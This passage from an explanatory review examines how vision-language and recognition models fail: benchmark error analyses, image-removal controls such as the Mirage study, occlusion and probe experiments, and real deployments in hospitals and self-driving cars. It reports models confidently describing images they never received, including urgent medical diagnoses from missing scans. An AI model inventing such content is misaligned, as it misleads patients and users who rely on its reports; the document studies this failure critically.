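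Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers on Humanity's Sixth Sense by cause. They attributed 53% to errors in perception, such as misjudging size or which way something faces; 41% to errors in inferring what the picture doesn't show; and only 5% to faulty logic, meaning a bad conclusion drawn from a correct reading of the scene. The boundary between the two larger groups is debatable. The team counted missing a decisive visual cue, the cause of 21% of all failures, as an error in inference. Counting it as an error in perception would raise perception's share to nearly three quarters.

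Kanade and Ganu (2026), in *Do You See Me*, found that models sometimes reach the right answer while misinterpreting an important part of the picture, so looking only at wrong answers will miss some misreadings.

If perception is the main problem, more reasoning should help only a little. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning gave far smaller gains on visual tasks than on text and symbols. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, extra reasoning usually raised accuracy, but not for every kind of question. GPT-6 Astra's score on questions about past events fell from 64% to 50% when the researchers increased its reasoning effort from "high" to the next level. The test averages about 47 questions for each of its 11 kinds, so this fall is only about seven answers and may be partly chance.

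Better-suited training may help more. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) gave existing models such as Qwen3-VL more training on spatial tasks and reported the best results to date on five spatial benchmarks.

### Cropping, drawing and measuring

Models can now also inspect an image with tools, for instance by enlarging part of it or drawing a line across it. Guo and colleagues tested this on 388 of their questions by running models inside Claude Code and Codex, programs that let a model write and run code. Claude Code raised Claude Opus 5's accuracy from 30.8% to 51.3% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 41.2% to 57.7%. Codex added only five to seven percentage points, but GPT-6 Astra had the highest score with tools, at 59.3%. The table combines the failures of all the models tested with tools.

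| Cause of failure | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object or role | 181 | 147 |
| Wrong facing direction | 117 | 93 |
| Wrong size or fit | 137 | 105 |
| Missed cue | 154 | 110 |
| Overlap in the picture mistaken for alignment in depth | 102 | 101 |
| All failures | 944 | 759 |

Zooming in helped models find small details and identify objects. It made no difference to errors about depth, as expected, since enlarging a flat picture adds no information about distance. The gains can't be credited to the tools alone, because inside Claude Code the models also produced more than ten times as much reasoning text per question as in a single pass, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

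Models also don't always use what their tools reveal. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, gave Gemini Flash models altered versions of classic optical illusions. In the Hering illusion, straight lines look bent, but some of the altered pictures contained lines that really were bent. The models usually drew a straight reference line in the right place, yet often reported that the bent line was straight, even when it clearly curved away from the reference. This is good evidence for the influence of expectation, because the models had drawn a picture that contradicted their answer. Wang and Wang describe the pattern from the models' records but do not say how often it occurred.

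Their colour example is less convincing. They criticise a model for calling two greys effectively the same when their codes differed by one brightness level out of 256. No person could see that difference, and they note that image compression can create such differences between identical colours.

Inspecting an image more does not always lead to better answers. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gives models image tools and 161 questions about scientific pictures, and counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right in all three attempts. In early November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 63%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored almost the same (60% and 59%), although Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often.

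One of these questions asks for the weight range of a numbered protein spot, which a model has to read from a scale at the side of the picture. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the picture once and answered correctly. Grok 4.7 looked at 20 versions of it, with grids and guide lines, and answered incorrectly, apparently because it measured the position of the printed number and its pointer instead of the faint spot.

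### How the ranking compares with ImageNet

Model families rank differently on ImageNet than on questions about relations, counts and space. EVA-02 and SigLIP 2 both clearly beat GPT-5.4 in the 2026 relabeling study. But EVA-02 is a supervised classifier and can't attempt these questions, and image-text models earlier than SigLIP 2 did little better than chance when a caption's meaning depended on word order. Someone who chose a model for describing scenes by its ImageNet score would therefore start with the wrong families.

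There is less evidence for general-purpose models because results on both kinds of test have been published for only a few. GPT-5.4, which had the highest ImageNet score of the three in the relabeling study, ranks 22nd of 34 models on Blueprint-Bench 2, with a score of 0.271. The models ahead of it are mostly newer and might also beat it on ImageNet.

The scene tests rank models in a fairly similar order. Seventeen models have scores on both Humanity's Sixth Sense and Blueprint-Bench 2, and the rank correlation is about 0.88, where 1 would mean an identical order. Both tests may depend on the same spatial ability, or newer models may just be better at most things. GPT-6 Luna is one of the exceptions, coming last of the 17 on Humanity's Sixth Sense but tying for tenth on Blueprint-Bench 2, which involves drawing floor plans.

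## Removing the image from the test

It is sometimes possible to answer a question about a picture from its wording alone. Someone asked "What colour is the banana?" can say "yellow" without looking and will usually be right. To measure how much of a score comes from the wording, researchers ask every question again without the picture. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish test for vision-language models, describes the usual control, which removes only the image and keeps the prompt and scoring rules the same. The team also ran the reverse test, leaving out the question but keeping the image and the answer options, because models can sometimes pick the right option from the list alone.

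The problem is nearly as old as research on visual question answering. In 2017 Yash Goyal and colleagues pointed out that in the best-known early dataset, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is". "Yes" was right for 87% of those beginning "Do you see a", because people looked at the pictures as they wrote the questions and mostly asked about things they could see. Goyal's team paired each question with a second, similar picture for which the answer was different.

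Test builders can largely avoid questions that models can answer without the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), open models answered 40% to 69% of the basic questions correctly with the image and only 5% to 9% without it. On many widely used tests, models score much higher without the image.

### The Mirage study

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026) tested four leading models with the images removed: Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro. The six benchmarks were three of medical or microscope images, two of videos, and the college-level MMMU-Pro. The prompts still told the models to answer from the image. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy, and the medical benchmarks were the most susceptible to being answered without images.

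The models also described images they had not received, which the team calls the mirage effect. To measure it, the team wrote 200 questions about nonexistent images and counted replies that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed doubt. On average, the models gave such replies more than 60% of the time. One reported exactly 98 people in a crowd, and another read out a Texas licence plate. When the prompt also told the models to rely on visual evidence, most gave such replies 90% to 100% of the time.

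The team then asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, in prompts that falsely listed one attachment but included no image. The model reported illnesses far more often than normal findings, and its common answers included urgent conditions such as heart attack and melanoma. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis.

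How often models answer without the image depends partly on the answer format. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test that removed the pictures from questions about charts. GPT-5.2 Thinking attempted an answer 88.8% of the time when the prompt set strict rules, such as replying only with a whole number, and 54% of the time when the rules were looser. Asadi and colleagues' multiple-choice prompts likewise required the model to select exactly one answer, which discouraged it from reporting that the image was missing.

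The paper's most striking result comes from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. A small language model with 3 billion parameters, which cannot process images, was trained on 100,000 of the public training questions and answers. On held-out questions, it beat every leading vision-language model in the comparison, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. The underlying language model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have already memorised the test.

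Unlike the radiologists, the small model had trained on 100,000 examples of how the test's writers phrase questions and choose wrong options, and those patterns were evidently enough for a top score. This is strong evidence that ReXVQA scores are a poor measure of the ability to read X-rays. The evidence is weaker for the larger models' scores, because those models may not have learned the same patterns.

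### Allowing for lucky guesses

Asadi and colleagues summarise the control with a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images.

A model that scores 80% with images and 60% without them has a mirage score of 75%. But if each question has four options, random guessing would already give 25%. Subtracting chance accuracy c from both figures gives the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that survives:

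(accuracy without images − c) / (accuracy with images − c) = (60 − 25) / (80 − 25) = 64%.

The study does not make this correction. This matters most for VQA-RAD, its radiology benchmark, because the questions are yes-or-no. A model that scored 80% with the X-rays and 50% without them, by guessing, would have a mirage score of 62.5% despite showing no skill without the images.

For three benchmarks, the study also reports how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images. The last column below shows the results after the correction, with chance taken as 25% on MMMU-Pro, which had four options here, and 20% on the other two, which had five.

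| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
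| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |

The correction lowers the average of these nine scores from 63% to 47%, which is still high for models that were given no images. However, Gemini-3-Pro was the most accurate of the three models with images and the least accurate without them, so it gained the most from having the images.

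The counts also conflict with one of the study's headline claims, that accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy images added in every case. On MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them. The gain was also larger than the score without images on MicroVQA. The counts may come from a separate run.

### Telling the model to guess

Benchmark builders often look for questions that don't need the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with silently leaving the image out. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks when they told it to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it was less accurate in 23 subjects, more accurate in five and equally accurate in two.

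Their explanation is that when a model is told to guess, it reasons cautiously from the question's text, but when it proceeds as if it had the image, it also draws on patterns learned from similar tests. Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images rose when the prompt named the benchmark, which supports this explanation. But the comparison covers only one model, and the added instruction also asked it to write out a reason for its choice, which could itself have affected accuracy. The team acknowledges that this explanation is an inference.

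The usual check, which removes questions that text-only models can solve, misses too many that models can answer without the image. MMMU-Pro applied this check, and the three models in the table still answered 45% to 50% of the remaining questions correctly without images.

### Filtering questions with B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a procedure for making existing benchmarks fairer. Each model compared first answers every question without images and without any warning that they are missing. The researchers then delete every question that at least one model got right, and score all the models, with images, on the rest. The arrows show each model's accuracy before and after the filter.

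| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0 → 67.1% | 68.0 → 68.2% | 81.0 → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5 → 41.1% | 65.9 → 39.1% | 77.8 → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5 → 15.4% | 63.5 → 22.1% | 68.8 → 23.2% |

The filter removed about three quarters of each benchmark, but many of those questions may have been sound. Suppose every question on a four-option test required the picture. Three models guessing independently without it would all miss a given question with probability 0.75³, or 42%, so B-Clean would still delete 58% of the test. With five options, it would delete 49%.

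B-Clean also selects questions that models got wrong without the image, so questions with wrong answer keys are probably overrepresented among those that remain, as mislabelled images were on ImageNet. This could be one reason why accuracy on MicroVQA fell to around the 20% expected from chance. The remaining questions may also have been very hard, or the models may have repeated their earlier wrong answers even with the image.

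Asadi and colleagues advise using the filtered scores only to compare the models that took part in the filtering. They report that rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks. Both times, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places and ended up at most two points apart. A gap that small could easily be chance on about 500 questions. Gemini-3-Pro came first on every benchmark before and after filtering.

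### Does a model ignore an image it has?

Gary Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, called the study damning and took the chest X-ray result as a sign that something is deeply wrong. The X-ray test is clearly flawed, but the result doesn't show that the models are blind. A model that answers from the text when there is no image may still use an image when there is one. Similarly, a person who could guess 60% of the answers from the wording would still look at the pictures if they had them.

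Testing without images gives only a minimum for how often the model uses them. If accuracy is 60% without images and 80% with them, the images turned at least 20% of the answers from wrong to right. The model may also have used the images on many questions it could have answered correctly without them.

The filtered benchmark is good evidence that models do use images, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim otherwise. All three models had missed the remaining 428 MMMU-Pro questions without images, but with images they got 67% to 73% right. If they had ignored the images, they would mostly have repeated their wrong answers, and fresh random guesses would have been right only 25% of the time.

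*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models on questions from ten fields, including chest X-rays, documents and video frames. The image added between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the field.

They trace the mirage effect to training, which rewards a model for giving the right answer however it finds it. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. The best possible model that ignores images has a higher training loss than the best model that uses them by

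I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where H is the average uncertainty about the answer. Suppose the image always settles a yes-or-no question, so that the last term is zero. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, ignoring the image costs 1 bit per question. If "no" is right 90% of the time, it costs 0.47 bits, and at 99% only 0.08. Ordinary training data also never pair a question with a missing or unrelated image, so nothing teaches the model to decline.

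Ahmed and colleagues trained open models to decline when a question came with a black image, a wrong image from the same field or one from a different field. Across 15 training runs on ten models, the share of these questions that produced a mirage fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The remaining mirages were mostly on wrong images from the same field. The training also made models decline some valid questions, at rates from 3.5% to 25% in four runs of one model.

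On MMStar, a benchmark not used in training, the mirage rate fell from 38% to 5%, while accuracy with the proper images stayed within one point of the original model's. How often a model answers without an image can therefore change greatly while its accuracy with images barely changes. This is a good reason not to treat a high mirage rate as a measure of poor vision.

### Hiding part of the image

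A more direct way to test whether a model uses an image is to hide parts of it. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this with seven open models, mainly on POPE, a test of whether models can tell if a given object is in a picture. The table shows accuracy for four of the models.

| Model | Whole image | Half blacked out | Three quarters blacked out | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
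| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 87% | 81% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 98% | 86% | 80% | 50% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 94% | 89% | 80% | 57% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94% | 87% | 76% | 50% |

Without an image, accuracy was at or near chance, so the wording of the questions cannot explain these models' POPE scores. Lan and colleagues found it more striking that accuracy fell so little when most of the picture was black, and they concluded that benchmark scores overstate how much models rely on visual detail.

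POPE's format makes the fall in accuracy look smaller than it is. Half of its questions are about absent objects, and a model can get all of these right by answering "no" whenever it doesn't see the object. If it also finds 60% of the objects that are present, it scores 80%, so a model that scores about 80% with three quarters of the image hidden could be missing two in five of the objects present. Qwen3-VL-32B kept 31 of its 46 points above chance, or about two thirds.

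The team also hid only the object in question in pictures that contained it. With the whole picture visible, the seven models answered that the object was present 93% to 99% of the time. When the team blacked out the object's exact shape, they still did so 67% to 94% of the time. The visible outline can partly justify this answer, because a black patch in the shape of a baseball glove on a player's hand is decent evidence of a glove. Blacking out a rectangle around the object, which also hides its outline, lowered the range to 44% to 84%.

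In a harder version, an image generator replaced the object with an unrelated one, so the right answer was "no". Six models still answered "yes" between 27% and 63% of the time. They had almost always said "yes" to the original images, so their answers clearly depended on the object, but the rest of the scene often influenced them more than the replacement object did. Models that report four legs on a five-legged dog make a similar mistake.

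Hiding the object also weakened the models' preference for "yes" in many cases where the answer stayed the same. Lan and colleagues measured this preference as ln p(yes) − ln p(no). If it falls from 4 to 1, the probability of "yes" drops from 98% to 73%, but accuracy doesn't change because the model still answers "yes".

When the team added "unknown" as an answer option, six of the seven models never chose it for a missing image, and the other chose it 11% of the time. Yet Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-32B chose it about 80% of the time when heavy noise covered the picture. These two models could recognise an unreadable image but did not treat a missing one the same way, which fits Ahmed and colleagues' point that training doesn't cover missing images.

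### Probing the model's internal activity

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, that they were answering without really using the image they were given. They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict something about a model's behaviour from its internal activity. Training a probe requires labelled examples, but nobody can tell from an answer alone whether the model used the image.

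The team therefore compared each answer with the model's answer to the same question without the image. If the two answers agreed and had similar wording, the answer with the image counted as mirage-like. If the model's response without the image was that it couldn't answer, the answer with the image counted as grounded. To keep probes from relying on the topic, the team reworded each question four times and looked for cases where different wordings of the same question about the same image received different labels.

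On radiology questions, probes of the models' main internal signal identified the label 72% to 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. A classifier given only the text of the answers was right 59% to 62% of the time. On the two multiple-choice benchmarks, the probes were right 65% to 68% of the time for Ovis but only 57% to 58% for Qwen.

Another kind of probe, which used the difference between the model's activity with and without the image, did much better, at 96% to 97% on the radiology questions. This high accuracy is not surprising, because the labels also came from comparing those two cases. When a model writes nearly the same answer twice, its activity should be similar both times.

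The labels used for all the probes don't show whether the model looked at the image. If a model examines an X-ray, correctly finds no pneumonia, and would have written the same thing without the X-ray, its answer is still labeled mirage-like. The probes may therefore be detecting questions with predictable answers.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages come in two forms. The model either answers from the wording alone or builds a false picture internally and answers from that. Their evidence is that 98% of the mirage-like answers on the radiology test were to questions that another AI model judged impossible to answer without the image, compared with 58% and 50% on the other two tests. They describe this as a hypothesis and their main finding as a correlation. Testing the hypothesis would require altering the internal activity that the probes detect and checking whether the model's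 use of the image changes.

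## Failures and successes in hospitals and on roads

Hospitals and car makers use recognition models together with scanners or cameras, other software, and people who act on the models' answers. Any of these can cause a failure or prevent one. Records from real use are therefore good evidence about whole systems, but often weak evidence about recognition alone.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

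*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a group of hospitals in Indiana. The researchers trained neural networks on X-rays from the first two sources and kept Indiana's for testing. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

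| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained on one hospital's data did worse at the other training hospital than at its own. The network trained on both had the largest drop, from 0.931 on the mixed test to 0.815 in Indiana, but this overstates how poorly it did in Indiana because the mixed test was unusually easy. The same network scored only 0.733 and 0.805 when tested on each training hospital separately.

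A program could score well just by identifying the hospital, because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. About 92% of the pneumonia X-rays therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from NIH. If a program gave every Mount Sinai X-ray the same score and every NIH X-ray the same lower score, it would correctly rank a random pair of one pneumonia X-ray and one other in 74% of cases (0.92 × 0.80). It would tie in another 25%, when both came from the same hospital. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

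A network can easily learn this shortcut. The team trained one to identify the hospital each X-ray came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. It used the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital.

To test whether networks exploit such differences, the team built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every set, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

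| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did on X-rays from familiar sources, but none of that gain carried over to Indiana. This is strong evidence because the team changed only the imbalance in pneumonia rates between hospitals. It is less certain that the imbalance made the networks worse in Indiana, since Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia and each AUC there could be off by about 0.09.

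In a clinic, the effect would show up as false alarms. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the network trained on both hospitals correctly cleared 71% of the X-rays without pneumonia in the mixed test but only 23% in Indiana. Of the Indiana X-rays it flagged, 1.3% showed pneumonia, barely more than the 1.0% of all Indiana X-rays that did.

The study also could not separate the effects of other differences between the hospitals. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were bedside scans of inpatients, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients. Mount Sinai's X-rays were labeled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, so some of the difference in rates reflects a looser definition.

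### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, several teams trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector. Their positive X-rays came from a collection of 408 images taken from journal figures and websites, and their negative ones came from an NIH collection of 112,120. The detector did well on new images from the same collections but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. A detector trained on the Spanish X-rays also did poorly elsewhere, although its positive and negative images came from the same region.

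The team ruled out some other explanations. Simpler models lost just as much performance. The drop also remained when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so a different definition of the disease did not cause it.

They then swapped the small markers that show which side of the body is which between a COVID-19-positive and a COVID-19-negative X-ray. The negative X-ray's predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. The test used only one pair of images, but it shows directly that a medically irrelevant marker could dominate the prediction.

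DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a detector can score well at a new hospital by using a shortcut that works there too. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at both familiar and new hospitals, and either could be linked to infection in both places. The team concludes that only a minority of their detectors' performance came from signs of disease. This goes further than their measurements, which show that half of the performance did not transfer but do not show how much of the other half depended on shortcuts.

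The choice of data affects which shortcuts a model can learn. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found that positive and negative X-rays differed in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found no clinically usable models. It offers free software that picks out X-rays for developers to check before training.

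Accuracy can also change within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of patients from the same institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on the second, which ran until January 2022.

Performance sometimes falls only slightly on a new group of patients. *Diagnosis and detection of pneumonia using weak-label based on X-ray images* (2023), a multi-centre study, reports an AUC of 0.995 in its main test and 0.984 in a second group of patients. However, its model distinguished X-rays showing pneumonia from normal ones, which is easier than finding pneumonia among patients with many other lung conditions. All these studies used stored images, so they don't show how using the models would have affected patients.

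### Retinal screening in Thailand

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, was tested on stored images before it was used in working clinics. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared it with human graders on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. All of these photographs were clear enough to grade, so the comparison could not show how the system would perform on unclear ones.

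Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses who used the system at eleven Thai clinics. Poor lighting in some rooms made many eye photographs too dark, which is a real covariate shift. The system rejected these photographs as ungradable rather than misreading them, so patients needed a new photograph or a visit to a specialist.

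Accuracy figures can leave out patients whose images the system rejects. Suppose a clinic photographs 1,000 patients and the system rejects the images of 200. If it grades 760 of the other 800 correctly, its accuracy is 95% for the patients it graded, but only 76% of all patients receive a correct automatic result.

A later study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 people as they were screened in the Thai programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The system gave results on the spot and was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease, judged against a panel of retina specialists. Clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, including those with ungradable photographs or poor eyesight as well as those with disease.

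This is better evidence of success than a test on stored images, because the photographs came from routine clinics and the results affected care. As a precaution, regional specialists also read every photograph, so the study measured the system's accuracy only under supervision. A commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, accepts that the data support the system's robustness but argues that the more valuable lessons concern the delivery of care, where important questions remain open.

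### The 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car's software had done. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

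| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

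The software never labelled her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it treated her as a new object and usually predicted that she would stay still. That record would have shown something moving steadily across the road, whatever its label. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

The car had enough time to stop. It was more than 100 metres away and travelling at 44 mph at first detection, and braking within the software's limits would have stopped it in a little over 40 metres.

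Other design decisions made the error worse. The software did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second because Uber was worried about violent braking for false alarms. Uber also designed it not to brake hard when braking could soften a crash but not prevent it. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking.

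The NTSB named the probable cause of the crash as the safety operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. She had spent 34% of the driving time looking down. The investigators found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. They also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture.

The changing labels in the crash came from radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The crash therefore provides little evidence about camera-based classifiers, although it is often cited as a failure of image recognition. It is better evidence that an unstable label can be dangerous when tracking and braking depend on it. Uber's cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times, so the crash also shows how little a familiar route protects against an unusual event.

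### Driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which depends more directly on cameras. The system steers and brakes while a driver watches the road. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and added software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

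NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation of Tesla's FSD system in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. By the time it closed that stage in March 2026, it had counted nine such crashes, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system in the crashes it reviewed did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's records included further crashes in similar conditions, in which the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

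NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that covers about 3.2 million vehicles. It is also examining six more recent incidents. Tesla had started work on an update to the warning software in June 2024, and it concluded from its own analysis that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In July 2026, NHTSA was still collecting evidence and had not announced a finding that the cars were defective.

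The alleged defect is that the system fails to warn the driver, which is a different fault from misreading the road. The classifiers whose confidence barely falls when their accuracy does have a similar fault. A driver who is warned several seconds before the system becomes unreliable can take over, but a warning just before impact comes too late to help.

Calculating an error rate from nine crashes requires knowing how many miles Tesla's system drove in poor visibility. Nine crashes in 10 million such miles would be one per 1.1 million miles, while nine in a billion would be one per 111 million. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, which would help, but it does not ask for the miles driven in fog or glare. A fair comparison with human drivers would also require knowing how often people crash in the same conditions.

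The count of nine is also uncertain. Tesla said limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting. When a driver notices the danger and brakes in time, there is presumably no crash report, so crash records also miss many recognition failures. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more deadly crashes in federal filings in November. Redactions limit what the public can learn about them, and a report that a system was switched on does not establish that it caused the crash.

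Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some highways. NHTSA found that in two fatal crashes in 2024, cars using it had hit stationary vehicles at night while travelling at over 70 mph. NTSB (2026) concluded that the drivers' overreliance on the system contributed to both crashes. Both involved darkness, high speed, inattentive drivers and a system that failed to stop, so it's impossible to tell from these crashes how much harder darkness made it to detect the vehicles.

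A system can also brake when nothing is there. NHTSA investigated 695,000 Teslas over unexpected slowing and closed the case in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Making a system slower to react reduces false alarms, as Uber intended, but increases the risk of reacting too late to a real person.

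### Waymo in 2026

Waymo's taxis have no driver to notice a mistake. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones and that the department called the freeway service an imminent hazard to public safety. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, reports that one car had also tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the company's second freeway pause of the year.

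These incidents do not show that the cars failed to recognise objects. Waymo's cars use lidar and radar as well as cameras, and a car that tries to drive around a patrol vehicle has presumably detected it. It apparently did not understand that the officer was holding back traffic on purpose. In a construction zone, a car might fail to detect the cones, detect them but not understand that they close the lane, or understand the closure and still choose a bad path. Press accounts do not establish which happened. The second would be a failure of scene understanding and the third a failure of planning, and an object recognition score would capture neither.

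Waymo's overall crash record is much better. In a company analysis that *Fortune* reported in November 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June. Unlike the Tesla investigation, this analysis includes the distance driven, which makes it possible to calculate a crash rate. If comparable drivers had one injury crash per million miles, they would have had about 270, and an 82% reduction would leave about 49. With those numbers, chance alone would shift the 82% figure by only about five percentage points either way.

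The larger uncertainty is whether the human drivers are comparable. The result depends on how Waymo itself chose to match roads, times of day and reporting of minor injuries. The evidence is also weaker for deaths. If comparable drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they would be expected to have only about three over the distance studied, too few for a precise comparison.

The crash record and the freeway ban are compatible. An average over 270 million miles can be very good even if the cars handle a rare situation badly, and Waymo says that the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions. The crash data also end in June, and they are weak evidence of how the cars handle freeway closures unless the cars encountered many of them.

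### Safeguards around recognition

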